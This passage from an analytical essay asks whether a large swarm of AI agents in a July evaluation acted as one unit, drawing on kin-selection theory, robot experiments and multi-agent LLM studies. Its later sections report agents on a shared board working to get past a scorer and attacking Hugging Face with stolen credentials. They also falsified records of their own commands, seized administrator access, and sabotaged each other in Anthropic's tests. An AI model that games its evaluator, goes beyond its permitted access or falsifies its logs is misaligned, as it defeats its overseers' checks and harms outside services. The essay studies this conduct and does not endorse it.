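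*b* × P(partner is a carrier, given a carrier) − *c* > *b* × P(partner is a carrier, given a non-carrier)

If we call the difference between the two probabilities *r*, this becomes

*rb* > *c*

Biologists call *r* relatedness. It is 0 for partners who meet at random, usually 0.5 for full siblings, and 1 for clones in a varied population.

For example, suppose that one animal in five carries the gene, each carrier has a single copy, and partners are full siblings. A carrier's sibling has a 60 per cent chance of carrying the gene and a non-carrier's sibling has a 10 per cent chance, so *r* is 0.5. If each carrier gives up one offspring to help its partner have three more, carriers gain 0.6 × 3 − 1 = 0.8 offspring on average and non-carriers gain 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so the gene spreads. If the help gives the partner only 1.5 more offspring, carriers lose 0.1 and non-carriers gain 0.15, so the gene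 dies out.

Hamilton's rule looks like the inequality λ*B* > *c* for an agent that cares about its peers, with *r* in place of λ. But λ describes how an agent chooses, while *r*, as *The purpose of adaptation* defines it, is a statistical association between the inherited traits of partners. An animal can follow the rule without caring about its relatives or even recognising them. The rule predicts when a willingness to sacrifice will spread, but not what, if anything, the animal is trying to achieve.

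### Why altruism doesn't make a superorganism

In 1911 the entomologist William Morton Wheeler compared an ant colony to a single organism, and biologists later called such colonies superorganisms. According to *Revising the Superorganism*, Wheeler was impressed that colonies persist, develop, act as a unit and, in some species, reproduce as one. Animals can be altruistic without being nearly this unified. Two sisters with an *r* of a half will evolve to help each other only when the recipient gains more than twice what the helper loses. If the pair were a single organism maximising one total, either sister would help whenever the gain exceeded the loss. The two thresholds are the same only when *r* is 1.

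Gardner and Grafen (2009), in *Capturing the superorganism*, worked out when we can treat a group as an agent that tries to reproduce as much as possible. They started from an equation by George Price that splits natural selection into selection between groups and selection between members of the same group.

The two parts can have opposite effects. Suppose there are two groups of 100 animals, one with 80 altruists and one with 20. Each animal has five offspring plus ten times the share of altruists in its group, minus one if it is an altruist. In the first group, altruists have 12 offspring each and the others have 13. In the second, they have 6 and 7. Altruists do worse within both groups, but they have 1,080 offspring in total and the others have 820, so their share of the population rises from 50 to 57 per cent. Hamilton's rule gives the same result. The average altruist lives in a group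 where 68 per cent are altruists, and the average non-altruist in one where 32 per cent are. The difference, 0.36, is *r*, and 0.36 × 10 − 1 = 2.6, which is how many more offspring the average altruist has than the average non-altruist.

Altruism spreads in this example, but Gardner and Grafen would not call either group a superorganism, because selection among its members still works against the group. They looked for six links between what selection does and what a group would do if it were maximising its reproduction. One link is that no new gene can spread if every group is already doing as well as it can. The more of these links hold, the better justified we are in predicting evolution by asking what would be good for the group. Twyman and Gardner (2026), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, extended the analysis to insect colonies in which only the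 queen reproduces.

| Members of the group | Links that hold | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Clones | Six | Members have no genetic differences for selection to act on |
| Genetically varied, with equal expected success | Four | The genes for a better group may never come together in one group |
| One queen and sterile workers | Six | Only colonies compete, though the queen must be related to the workers for their genes to spread |
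| Varied and competing | None | Selection within the group can favour what harms it |

### Workers that sting and lay eggs

Honeybee workers die for the colony, but they can also compete with it. A worker can't mate, but she can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Other workers usually eat these eggs. Biologists call this policing, and relatedness explains how it benefits the workers. A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 0.25, compared with 0.375 to a full sister's sons and 0.125 to a half-sister's. Most workers in a colony are half-sisters because the queen mates with many males. If she mates with ten, and each fathers an equal share, a worker's relatedness to another worker's son averages 0.15. The worker therefore passes on more of her genes indirectly if she destroys the egg and helps raise a brother instead.

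Gardner and Grafen think policing represses competition in honeybee colonies so thoroughly that we can explain most of what a colony does by what benefits the colony. They also conclude that sterile workers are neither necessary nor sufficient for a superorganism. A clonal group can be a superorganism even if all its members breed, and sterile workers can still conflict with their queen over how many males and females to raise.

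Few insect societies fit the ideal. Twyman and Gardner write that biologists have found a single queen in complete control of reproduction only in some stingless bees and some ants. Workers in many other species can lay male eggs, and ant colonies often have several queens. If the model allows for either, all six links fail. We therefore can't tell from a dead guard at the nest entrance which kind of colony it belonged to. We would have to look at who reproduces and what happens to those that try.

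### How much conflict is too much

Many biologists and philosophers who study multilevel selection, in which selection acts on groups and their members at once, think this standard is too strict. Sober and Wilson point out that altruism can spread to nearly every animal in a population even while selection within groups works against it. They call it a group adaptation if it spreads because groups with more altruists do better. This requires selection among groups to outweigh selection within them, not to be the only kind at work.

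Sober and Wilson also object to Gardner and Grafen's view that an animal's traits always serve its inclusive fitness, which is its effect on its own reproduction and on that of its relatives, weighted by relatedness. They reply that this view counts every successful sacrifice as genetic self-interest, even when selection acted only between groups. That makes the claim nearly empty, like saying that EARLY[big] pursued its own goal because it wanted to do as the others asked.

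They also disagree about policing. Gardner and Grafen say it can't be a group adaptation, because a group has to suppress its internal conflicts before it can have adaptations. Sober and Wilson answer that groups whose members punish cheats to their own disadvantage may outcompete other groups, so policing can evolve for the group's benefit before the group is a superorganism.

Clarke, in *Adaptation, multilevel selection and organismality*, finds both positions consistent and thinks no fact could settle the choice between them. Gardner and Grafen want the word "adaptation" to apply only to things whose parts share one purpose, while Sober and Wilson want it to allow for conflicting purposes at different levels. Clarke seems right, so part of the dispute over the July swarm may also be about what words mean. Two people could agree on how often the agents obstructed each other and still disagree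 about whether the swarm had a goal.

Okasha and Paternotte (2012), in *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, raise a problem for the other end of the scale, where there is no conflict. Some aphids live in clonal groups but hardly interact. These groups pass Gardner and Grafen's test, yet if one does better than another, it is probably because its aphids are each better at looking after themselves. By Williams's standard, the group's success is a side effect, like the improved soil. Having identical members helps, but group adaptation also requires them to do something together.

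### Cheating in a slime mould

The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, a slime mould, usually lives as single cells that eat bacteria in the soil. When food runs out, the cells gather into a small slug, crawl to a new place and form a stalk with spores on top. About 20 per cent of the cells die to make the stalk, which raises the others up to a few millimetres off the ground, where a passing insect can pick them up.

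If all the cells are clones, the dying cells' genes survive in the spores. But unrelated strains sometimes gather in the same slug, and a strain can then gain by letting others form the stalk. *In the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum, shortened stalks may limit obligate cheater success* (Medina, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) examines an extreme case, a strain that can't make a working stalk by itself but produces spores when mixed with a strain that can. The researchers mixed this cheater with its cooperative ancestor in seven proportions, from no cheaters to all cheaters, and measured the stalks. Without cheaters, the stalks were about 1.6 mm tall, and each additional 10 per cent of cheaters shortened them by about 0.13 mm.

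The cheaters probably gain by withholding their share of the stalk, since even a few of them made the stalks shorter. If they instead forced the cooperators to make more stalk, the stalks should have stayed at full height until cheaters made up about 80 per cent of the mixture. Shorter stalks probably spread fewer spores, though Medina and colleagues didn't test this. In an earlier experiment, fruit flies carried away fewer spores when researchers had flattened the stalks completely.

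Nobody has found cheaters of this kind in nature, where the cells in a stalk are mostly close relatives, so a cheater would often have no one to exploit. Such cheaters evolve readily in the laboratory when researchers keep mixing unrelated cells. *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* describes populations that evolved under these conditions and lost the ability to form fruiting bodies (the stalk and spores).

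Conflict also stays low because chance differences in nutrition and cell-cycle stage partly determine a cell's role. The July recruiters used a similar criterion when they looked for agents with little budget left.

A slime mould's stalk cell dies in much the same way whether it lifts its own clones or a cheater's spores. Watching only the dying cells therefore wouldn't show whether all the cells share one interest or some exploit the rest. The surviving cells are more informative. In July, their equivalent would be the agents that were never asked to volunteer, or that refused.

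### Robots that evolved to share

Few studies have tested Hamilton's rule quantitatively, because *b* and *c* are hard to measure in living things. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, avoided this problem by simulating small wheeled robots for which they could set *b* and *c*. Eight robots and eight pieces of food started in an arena, and a robot earned a reward by pushing food to a white wall. It could keep the reward or give it all to the other seven in equal shares.

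Each robot had 33 genes, which set the strengths of the connections in a small neural network that controlled its wheels and whether it shared. The genes were random at first, so the robots wandered and shared half the time. After each round, the robots that had collected or received the most reward were the most likely to pass on their genes, with occasional mutations. Each population had 200 groups and evolved for 500 generations.

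Waibel and colleagues set relatedness by filling groups with different mixtures of clones. For example, in a group with three copies of one robot, three of another and two of a third, the chance that a robot's companion is its clone is a quarter on average, so *r* is about 0.25. They tested five levels of relatedness from 0 to 1 with five ratios of cost to benefit, and ran each of the 25 combinations 20 times.

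Hamilton's rule predicts that sharing will spread when *r* is greater than *c*/*b*, and it did in every such case. When *r* was smaller than *c*/*b*, sharing almost disappeared. When they were equal, selection favoured neither behaviour. Sharing drifted up in some populations and down in others, but on average it stayed near its starting level of a half.

The fit is impressive because the robots broke some of the assumptions biologists usually make when they apply the rule. One is that each mutation has only a small effect, but in over 40 per cent of the robots tested, a single moderate mutation changed how much food the robot collected by more than a quarter. The experiment did keep one convenient assumption, that an act of sharing was worth the same however many others shared. That wasn't true in July, when one successful test of the scorer could have helped everyone and a second would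 have added little.

The robots couldn't remember past encounters or recognise their clones. Those in clonal groups evolved to share because sharing had benefited copies of the same genes, and they would presumably have kept sharing if moved into a group of strangers. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* also reports that robots paired with clones often helped each other, while those paired with strangers helped less than they would have by chance.

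### Robots built to make sacrifices

In *Strategic Sacrifice*, Ramshanker, Ko and Nagpal designed sacrifice into a group of robots that climb over metal structures to look for faults. Each robot needs to know its position. Calculating it exactly takes all of a robot's computing power, leaving none for inspection. A robot that estimates its position from its own movements can keep inspecting, but its estimate becomes less accurate over time. The engineers therefore had some robots give up inspection and act as reference points for the others.

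They calculated how many should do so. If *m* is roughly the number of other robots that a robot meets in the time it takes to get lost, the best share of reference robots is

(√(1 + *m*) − 1)/*m*

With eight meetings, a quarter of the robots should stop inspecting, and about half of the whole team will be doing useful work at any time. With 24 meetings, only a sixth need to stop, and about two-thirds will be doing useful work. Each robot follows a simple rule that makes it switch roles less readily the more often it meets others, and the team ends up close to the best division without any robot calculating the formula.

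The engineers recorded ten real robots moving over a metal cylinder and tested different rules on the recordings. Robots that looked after themselves did useful work 14 per cent of the time, while those that cooperated did so 28 per cent of the time. In a test with three robots, one became a permanent reference point for the other two. When the engineers cut communication, the robots kept their roles for about 30 seconds and then went back to finding their own positions.

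This team arguably has a goal, because its members rearrange themselves to keep the inspection going when circumstances change, and some give up their own work for it. The engineers chose that goal and wrote the rules to serve it. Waibel and colleagues also chose what their robots would earn rewards for, but they left it to evolution whether the robots would share them.

One of the ten inspection robots kept inspecting throughout a run while relying on others for its position. It could have helped more robots as a reference point where it was, and the team's useful time rose from 30 to 38 per cent when the engineers started it in that role. The robot looked like a free-rider, but it had followed the same rule as the others. Behaviour that looks like sacrifice can be just as misleading. None of these robots risked its existence, and a reference robot could return to inspecting, so "sacrifice"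 here means only that a robot gave up some work.

### What carries over to copies of a model

Copies of an AI model look like clones because their weights are identical, and a group of clones is the strongest candidate for having a single purpose. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* explains that the first multicellular bodies probably began without conflict because their cells were clones. One could similarly argue that the July agents had nothing to fight over and acted as one body, because about nine in ten of them had the same weights.

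The first difficulty is that a clone's relatedness to its groupmates, *r*, is 1 only because they are more like it than the rest of the population is. If every agent is a copy of the same model, there are no different agents to compare with, and *r* is undefined. Selection also needs differences to act on. In Waibel's experiment, sharing spread because groups of sharers outperformed groups of other robots. In July, copies of the research model had no rival version to outperform, and nothing they did changed the weights because the runs were an evaluation.

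Training had changed the weights earlier, but it doesn't reward runs the way reproduction rewards organisms. A run leaves no offspring, so it is more like a sterile worker, whose actions affect later generations only through a relative that breeds. When a worker bee dies to save her queen, the genes they share spread because the queen survives, without anyone having to credit the worker.

During training, the developer decides how to assign rewards. Rewarding each copy only for its own answer treats identical copies as if their relatedness (*r*) were 0, while a fully shared team reward treats them as if *r* were 1. A developer could also run a whole team on each of many different sets of weights and keep the set with the best total, which would be much closer to breeding clonal colonies. To predict whether a model will make sacrifices, we therefore need to know how its developer assigned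 rewards, not just that the copies have identical weights.

A more basic problem with calling the July swarm a superorganism is that it had no history of selection among groups. Gardner and Grafen disagree with Sober and Wilson about how much of this selection a group adaptation requires, but all four agree that it requires some. The swarm's message board did not come from a population of boards in which the more successful ones left descendants. OpenAI had wiped an earlier board, but not because it had done worse than another.

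If OpenAI rewarded teams of subagents for their joint results, training may have favoured only a willingness to help teammates. That willingness could be an adaptation, in Williams's sense, for finishing a shared task. Its usefulness to 1,200 agents with separate tasks would then be a side effect, much as better soil is a side effect of how worms live.

This history removes one reason to expect a group goal, but it doesn't rule one out. The inspection robots got their group goal from engineers, and people can found a company with a clear aim in an afternoon, without any selection among companies. The July agents could have set up a common goal in a few days. Evidence for that would have to come from how they behaved together, because neither their identical weights nor their training is enough reason to assume it.

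## Whether the swarm held together as one unit

A company can keep pursuing an aim after its founders leave because its roles, rules and records outlast them. If the July agents had set up a common goal within a few days, they would have needed something similar to sustain it. Hundreds of agents doing the same thing at once doesn't by itself show a common goal, because copies of one model may react alike.

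### Copies that make the same choice

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that ran on the same model and started building a computer game at the same moment. Eighteen of them each opened a separate branch of the shared code and named it "mvp-game-loop". They had apparently all chosen the name separately, though they looked like a team following a plan. Reacting alike can also leave all the agents worse off. In another experiment, agents with no other way to coordinate kept submitting jobs to a system with limited capacity. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

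In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four agents separately decided each round whether to request a resource that could serve only one or two of them. They couldn't communicate but saw how many had asked in recent rounds. Four agents sharing two units would overload the system 31 per cent of the time if each tossed a coin. Three agents sharing one unit would overload it 26 per cent of the time under the random rule that best matches demand to capacity. Agents on smaller models overloaded it 53.8 per cent of the time and agents on larger models 72.5 per cent, though the runs also differed in other ways.

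Mori and Johnson's explanation is that agents that reason in the same way about the same history move together. If *n* agents each make a request with probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the total is

*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

If each of four agents makes a given choice with probability *p* = ½, the variance in the number who make it is 1 if they choose independently and 4 if they always choose alike. Matching choices therefore make that number vary more, even when nobody is organising the agents.

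The paper also reports that the agents formed "tribes": aggressive (27 per cent), conservative (25 per cent) and opportunistic (48 per cent). A clustering program found these types of behaviour among 154 agents from 43 separate runs. Most members of a tribe never took part in the same run, so a tribe was a set of agents that behaved alike rather than a group that acted together. Mori and Johnson had told some agents to be cautious, contrarian or optimistic, and they accept that this wording may have helped to produce the types.

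A follow-up, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), reported something closer to real factions. Seven agents running on small, old models usually split into two opposing groups of three and a loner. However, a program outside the models organised the groups. It tracked each agent's loyalty to its tribe and moved the agent to a better match when that loyalty ran low. Johnson leaves open whether agents would form such groups unaided.

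We can distinguish coordination from a common reaction by checking whether one agent's behaviour still helps predict another's once we know what both were reacting to. Suppose two agents each check a service 90 per cent of the time after a fault and 10 per cent otherwise, and faults occur half the time. Both check it in 41 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent if their actions were unrelated. But once we know whether there was a fault, one agent's action doesn't help predict the other's. When agents divide up work, however, each becomes less likely to do a job that another has taken.

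The July swarm shows both patterns. PHASEONE10841 founded the main message board without knowing that other agents had started one on the same service about five hours earlier. On 9 July an agent called AIC71C made itself a mailbox on the board, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later 23619E set up an inbox, probably having come up with the idea independently. Inboxes went from a habit of the model to a convention of the group only when an agent looked at an existing one and copied it.

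### A light with two switches

Comparing agents' actions can miss coordination whose result depends on the combination of actions. Suppose two agents each control one of the two switches for a staircase light, which is on when the switches match and off otherwise. If each switch is up half the time, knowing the position of one doesn't help us predict whether the light is on, but we can tell from the positions of both. Information that we can get only from several parts together is called synergy, and information that we could get from any one of them is called redundancy.

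The table compares three arrangements. It measures information in bits, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.

| Arrangement | From A alone | From B alone | From both | Both, minus the separate amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The light is on when the switches match | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B copies A, and the light follows A | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| A and B each control a light of their own | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

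The last column equals synergy minus redundancy. It falls further as more agents duplicate A's behavior. If ten agents all did what A did, it would be 1 − 10, or −9.

Synergy alone doesn't show that agents are coordinating. If both agents flipped their switches at random, the first row would be unchanged, because the synergy comes from the wiring. To find coordination, we have to compare how the agents behave over time with how they would have behaved if they were unconnected.

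### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built such a test around a guessing game. Ten agents each name a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see each other's guesses or know how many others there are. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the total is 20 too high and all ten agents cut their guesses by 5, the next total is 30 too low. Agents that react alike therefore tend to overshoot, and a group does better if some change their guesses while others repeat theirs.

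One of Riedl's scores is

*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁)

*V*ₜ is the group's error in round *t*, *X*ₖ,ₜ is agent *k*'s guess, and *I* is the information that one quantity gives about another. The score is positive if the group's error gives more information about its next error than the total from the individual guesses, each measured separately.

Riedl then compared the real records with scrambled ones. One method shuffled the guesses among the agents, which removes any stable roles. Another shifted the agents' guesses in time relative to each other, which keeps each agent's own pattern but breaks the alignment between them. Shifting would also break alignment that came only from hearing the same feedback, so Riedl added a baseline model with no synergy between agents.

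The main experiment used GPT-4.1 and 600 groups, 200 for each of three sets of instructions. The first set gave agents only the rules, the second added a persona with a job and a personality, and the third added both a persona and advice to think about what other agents might do. Across all the groups, the score was higher than the scrambled records would predict. But only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups passed at the usual 5 per cent threshold, which is no more than chance would produce. The test can therefore detect a tendency across hundreds of groups, but it is of little use for deciding whether a single group was coordinated, which is what we would want to know about July.

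Riedl also calculated how well the guesses of any three agents together predicted the group's next error. The result was close to zero with the plain rules or a persona alone, but clearly positive when a sentence of advice also prompted agents to think about each other. Those agents had settled into stable, different roles while following the same overall signal. Riedl describes these groups as integrated, goal-directed units, though they were not significantly more likely to find the number.

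Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better. This makes sense if a team needs different contributions and some agreement on what they are for. Riedl also ran the game with four other models, and one of the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly stayed stuck in the cycle of overshooting. All of these results come from a single game, and Riedl warns that synergy is not a sign of sophisticated thought, since it also arises in very simple systems.

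### Newer measures, and what they would need from July

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) turns the same ideas into a general standard for claims that a group is more than the sum of its parts. The most rigorous available test checks whether some feature of the whole group predicts the future in a way that the parts do not, but it requires detailed statistics on every part. A less demanding measure, O-information, gives only the balance between synergy and redundancy. Researchers can also now train a program to find the group-level feature that gives the highest score, instead of choosing one themselves.

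Riedl and Rosas point out that perfectly cloned or synchronised parts can supply only redundant information. This counts against the idea that identical weights made the July swarm one agent. The July agents could complement each other only because their tasks, budgets and messages had made them behave differently.

Nobody has published a test of this kind on the July records. A full analysis is already impractical with six agents. A computer could compare 1,200 agents two at a time, about 719,000 pairs in all, but someone would first have to decide what counts as the swarm's state. Using the number of messages about Hugging Face could give the opposite answer from using the number of agents that passed, and Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory doesn't settle such choices.

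A simpler comparison, which may be more useful, is between the agents on the board and those that never found it, who were most of the agents OpenAI started on these problems. Any behavior equally common in both groups can't be the result of coordination on the board. The two groups would need to have equally hard problems for the comparison to be fair, because the board attracted agents with tasks that no model had solved.

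### Who led the board

The best evidence that the swarm was organised is that some agents continued work that others had begun. When PHASEONE[big] took over from the founder, about ten hours after the board began, it saw in the notes that the founder had already inspected one piece of software and concluded that it didn't need to inspect it again. Within hours it had split another investigation between itself and two other agents. It told one of them which parts to take so that they wouldn't duplicate work, whereas two copies that were only reacting alike would both have started with the same part.

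PHASEONE[big] wanted to delegate and, in its words, "not own everything", and it never came close to running the whole board. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 20 per cent of all assignments on 9 July and about 5 per cent by 11 July, or roughly 10 per cent overall. Its influence reached further because the agents it gave work to passed work on to others. Nine of the 30 sampled agents had assignments that traced back to it, but with a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17 to 48 per cent, or roughly 200 to 570 of the 1,200 agents. This range counts agents that received assignments, whether or not they carried them out.

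Leadership changed along with the work. When the attack on Hugging Face became the main work on the board on 11 July, agents called JAN183411 and LILY began coordinating it and directed other agents into separate "lanes". PHASEONE[big] sent out a few assignments related to it, but the agents that took them up found nothing it could use, and it seems to have lost interest. A company can change its leaders without breaking up, but it usually follows a procedure, whereas an agent on the board became a leader by sending assignments that others accepted.

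### Rules that nobody could enforce

The agents' rules for shared work included holds, vetoes and the rule that only a file's "owner" should change it. About 3,800 of the roughly 63,000 non-file messages on the board were of types such as holds, vetoes, plans and claims to a job.

These rules sometimes led agents to act against their first inclination. D waited and announced a countdown before replacing the file that only B was supposed to write, and one agent dropped its plan to send an email after 38148c vetoed it. Both cases are better evidence of organisation than a thousand agents agreeing, because the agents would probably have acted differently without the rule.

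The rules failed just as clearly in other cases. An agent that allows about 40 seconds for a veto formally follows the rule but defeats its purpose. Some agents ignored a hold, and an agent that obeyed it said they had probably overloaded a queue. The agent whose work was overwritten despite its hold decided to restore the work and post a veto. It still trusted the rules after they had failed, but it had little else to rely on, because agents could not punish each other or remove each other from the board.

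For most of the period, agents also couldn't be sure who had issued an instruction, because anyone could post under any name. CDA23, an important coordinator on 13 July, posted the first signed message that Wijk and colleagues traced. They think it developed the signing scheme largely so that agents could prove who had issued a hold, a veto or permission to proceed. By then, most of the agents that had led the attack were gone.

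Agents were better at building on each other's work than at controlling it. At least a dozen helped develop ways of falsifying the records of their own commands, and nearly a hundred reproduced the results. The first widely shared version could only add false output to the real output. One agent extended it, another later found a way to hide the real output, and a third then replaced the command itself. Some work was still duplicated, as KAM1196A came up with its own version of the last step within about half an hour of the third agent's announcement.

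### A rush of 533 agents

Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but this does not by itself show that the swarm was united. If word gets out that a bank is failing, most of its customers may try to withdraw their money on the same morning, although they have no common plan and each makes the others worse off.

The first hours, when hundreds of agents dropped what they were doing, look much like this. The afternoon looks more organised, because agents took on different parts of the attack and coordinators assigned some of those parts. The overall rate of joining does not show this change, and some of the agents it counts may have taken part only briefly.

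Wijk and colleagues don't report how often agents repeated work that another agent had already finished. We would need that figure to tell how organised the attack was, because an organised group of 500 should repeat far less work than 500 agents that each begin with the most obvious step.

### After most of the agents stopped

The agents that suddenly stopped early on 12 July included a large part of two batches that had started at different times. Wijk and colleagues think that something outside the swarm shut them down, since nobody on the board had discussed running out of budget at that moment. An analysis agent had picked out the eleven most important coordinators of the attack, and all were gone by early that morning.

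The loss is the closest thing to a test of whether the swarm depended on particular members. The attack faded, and no new coordinator of the same importance seems to have rebuilt it before Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. This suggests that the organisation behind the attack existed mainly in the agents that ran it. But the attack had also found nothing useful about the scorer, so interest might have faded anyway.

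On 13 July the remaining agents turned back to the internal service that hosted the board and gained administrator access. They still used holds and vetoes, and they added signatures. One agent found that a stolen Hugging Face credential no longer worked, reported this to the board, and marked that line of work as dead.

Riedl and Rosas describe a general trade-off that fits this pattern. Synergy is fragile because it depends on each contributor, while redundancy is robust because the same information exists in several places. The coordinators' plans depended on a few agents, but every regular user of the board knew its conventions, so the conventions survived the loss of hundreds of agents.

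Later still, a new set of agents found the board and adopted the first wave's practice of signing. Of the messages that Wijk and colleagues could sort by type, fewer than 1 per cent seem to date from after 13 July, compared with about 12 per cent of the files. But they sorted messages by agents' common wording, so they may have missed later messages in a different style. They did not investigate what the newcomers were trying to do.

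Calling the newcomers a revival of the old swarm would be a stretch. Agents can use what an earlier swarm left behind without joining its project. The newcomers would have continued that project only if they took up its unfinished work because it was unfinished, as PHASEONE[big] did with the founder's notes. The board's membership grew on 10 and 11 July because OpenAI started more agents, not because the board recruited its own replacements.

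### Anthropic's swarms

Anthropic deliberately built some of its swarms to compare them with agents working alone. In one experiment, it gave 45 agents the same instruction to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual computer and access to a shared forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new.

A swarm of agents running on the model Mythos Preview found 266 flaws this way while producing 27 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, or about ten flaws per million tokens. Independent agents found 21 in 6.5 million tokens, or about three per million. However, Anthropic had told the independent agents to search only the core of each project, and about half of the flaws the swarm found were elsewhere. Anthropic judges the two methods comparable within the core. The two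 methods found only 12 of the same flaws, because the swarm chose where to look, built tools and specialised in certain kinds of flaw.

This swarm divided its work well, but it didn't have to hold together, because the other agents could carry on if one missed a flaw. Anthropic therefore had other swarms build an online fantasy game in 12 hours, a task in which agents would depend on each other. It tried five models and between 10 and 80 agents. It tracked how many of the agents' proposed changes made it into the finished program, and how much agents worked on files that others had mostly written.

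In swarms of 80, agents on Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes and those on Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few of these were accepted, often because they conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes accepted. Telling the agents which teams to form, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference, and all the swarms produced bad games.

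A lack of conflict can thus mean that agents are working together or that they are avoiding each other. The July agents clashed over queues and files partly because they shared them. The broken holds are therefore a sign that their work was closely connected, and that they sometimes managed it badly.

Another of Anthropic's tests is similar to the staircase light. It gave four agents some shared facts and some private ones about a choice, such as whom to hire. The shared facts favoured the wrong option, and the agents could identify the right one only by combining what each knew privately. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85 per cent of cases, and groups on the other models in 17 to 36 per cent. The members of a swarm can therefore have all the knowledge they need between them and still fail to use it, even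 when they share a goal and can talk freely.

### Copies with conflicting tasks

Anthropic also told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. With every model tested, copies soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. They shut down each other's processes, locked each other out and disguised their own programs as somebody else's.

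How these fights ended depended on the model. Anthropic ran 120 fights with each model, lasting up to four hours. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most either ended with one agent forcing the others out or didn't end at all. Agents that reached a truce had usually worked out that the others were following conflicting instructions and were not hostile. Some apologised, removed their sabotage and asked for a human to step in.

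Anthropic's three copies had identical weights but incompatible tasks, so they were not a unit at the start. Cooperation was easier for the board's agents in July because one agent could pass without making another fail. We can't tell from July how long they would have kept cooperating in a real conflict over who got to pass.

### Notes left between test runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) came across a much looser group later the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it was testing seven models on simulated computer networks with access to the open internet. One agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left online. Later agents found and used them.

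This is minimal coordination, because the later agents couldn't have done what they did without the first one's help. But there is no mention in the published account of a division of work, shared rules or a leader, and each agent could use what it found purely for its own task. It was also rare, as AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions of all kinds in 10 of its 122 runs, and most came from a single agent's sustained effort. The July board began with much the same kind of message, so the two cases differ in the organisation that developed around the July message.

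### What the volunteers add

Of these cases, the July swarm was the most organised around work that continued after its members' runs ended. It still resembled a volunteer movement more than a firm, with several leaders, overlapping projects and rules that agents could ignore. Anthropic's flaw-finders had a clearer common task but hardly depended on each other. AISI's agents were barely a group, and Mori and Johnson's tribes were not groups.

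The July volunteers are only weak evidence that the swarm was unified. Agents can coordinate because each expects to gain, whereas a volunteer helps the group at its own expense. But the July volunteers mostly thought they had little to lose, so a loose crowd of helpful agents would have produced some volunteers too. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a unified swarm would produce volunteers like these 95 per cent of the time and a loose crowd 80 per cent. If we had thought the two equally likely, seeing the volunteers should raise our confidence in a unified swarm only from 50 to 54 per cent.

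Agents can even make sacrifices for rivals. In several of Anthropic's fights between three Mythos 5 agents, the agents agreed to a contest to see whose version of the program ran best. The losers then gave up their assigned task and let the winner take over. They kept the agreement after losing, which selfish agents in the lottery would not do. But their instructions had made them opponents, and in at least one case the winner had looked for a way to judge the contest that would seem neutral but favour its own version. The losers may have conceded only because it was a sensible way to deal with contradictory orders.

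The arrangements around a sacrifice are better evidence of unity than the sacrifice itself. Before URI23816B left its script for the scorer, a recruiter had found it and other agents had sent it code. Later volunteers used what it learned. This would show the same degree of organisation even if URI23816B had been about to stop anyway and had given up nothing.

A unified group should also care about what a volunteer leaves unfinished. The board's founder passed on its notes so that another agent could continue its research, but none of the published sacrifices includes a similar handover. The closest is 62370's advice that 53927 make a backup before its risky test, but 62370 may have meant only to help 53927 recover. In the published messages, the agents urging EARLY[big] to stop don't ask who would take over its work.

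## Whether the swarm's aims differed from its members' aims

OpenAI had assigned each agent on the July board to break a particular program using a particular flaw. Each agent also wanted to pass, by that method or another. Many also joined a shared project to find a way to pass that would work for everyone on the board. If the swarm had an aim of its own, that project is the obvious candidate.

The assigned task was the first aim to get less of the agents' attention. Wijk and colleagues found that in the board's early hours, most messages came from agents helping each other to produce valid solutions to their tasks. By 10 July, most concerned general ways of getting past the scorer. Self-interest alone could explain the change. A method that works on any program interests every agent, not just those with one particular program, so general projects attract more help.

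An agent's wish to pass is harder to separate from the shared project, because an agent that helped find a universal method could then use it. But the project didn't serve all its members equally. An agent with a clean run would have needed only an altered target to pass, while a poisoned agent also had to get the flag out of its transcript. PHASEONE[big], which was poisoned, organised work on both problems. A few of its early assignments were about legitimate ways to break its own target.

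### What 100 agents wanted from Hugging Face

The best figures on motives come from labels that an analysis agent gave to 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face between about 8 and 9 a.m. UTC on 11 July. An agent could have several labels.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their task, or other agents' records | 89 |
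| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring because there was an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the collective or returning favours | 21 |

Concern for the group rarely appeared alone. The agents received 367 labels in total, nearly four each. Only three agents lacked the scorer label, so at least 18 of the 21 that wanted to help others were also interested in the scorer.

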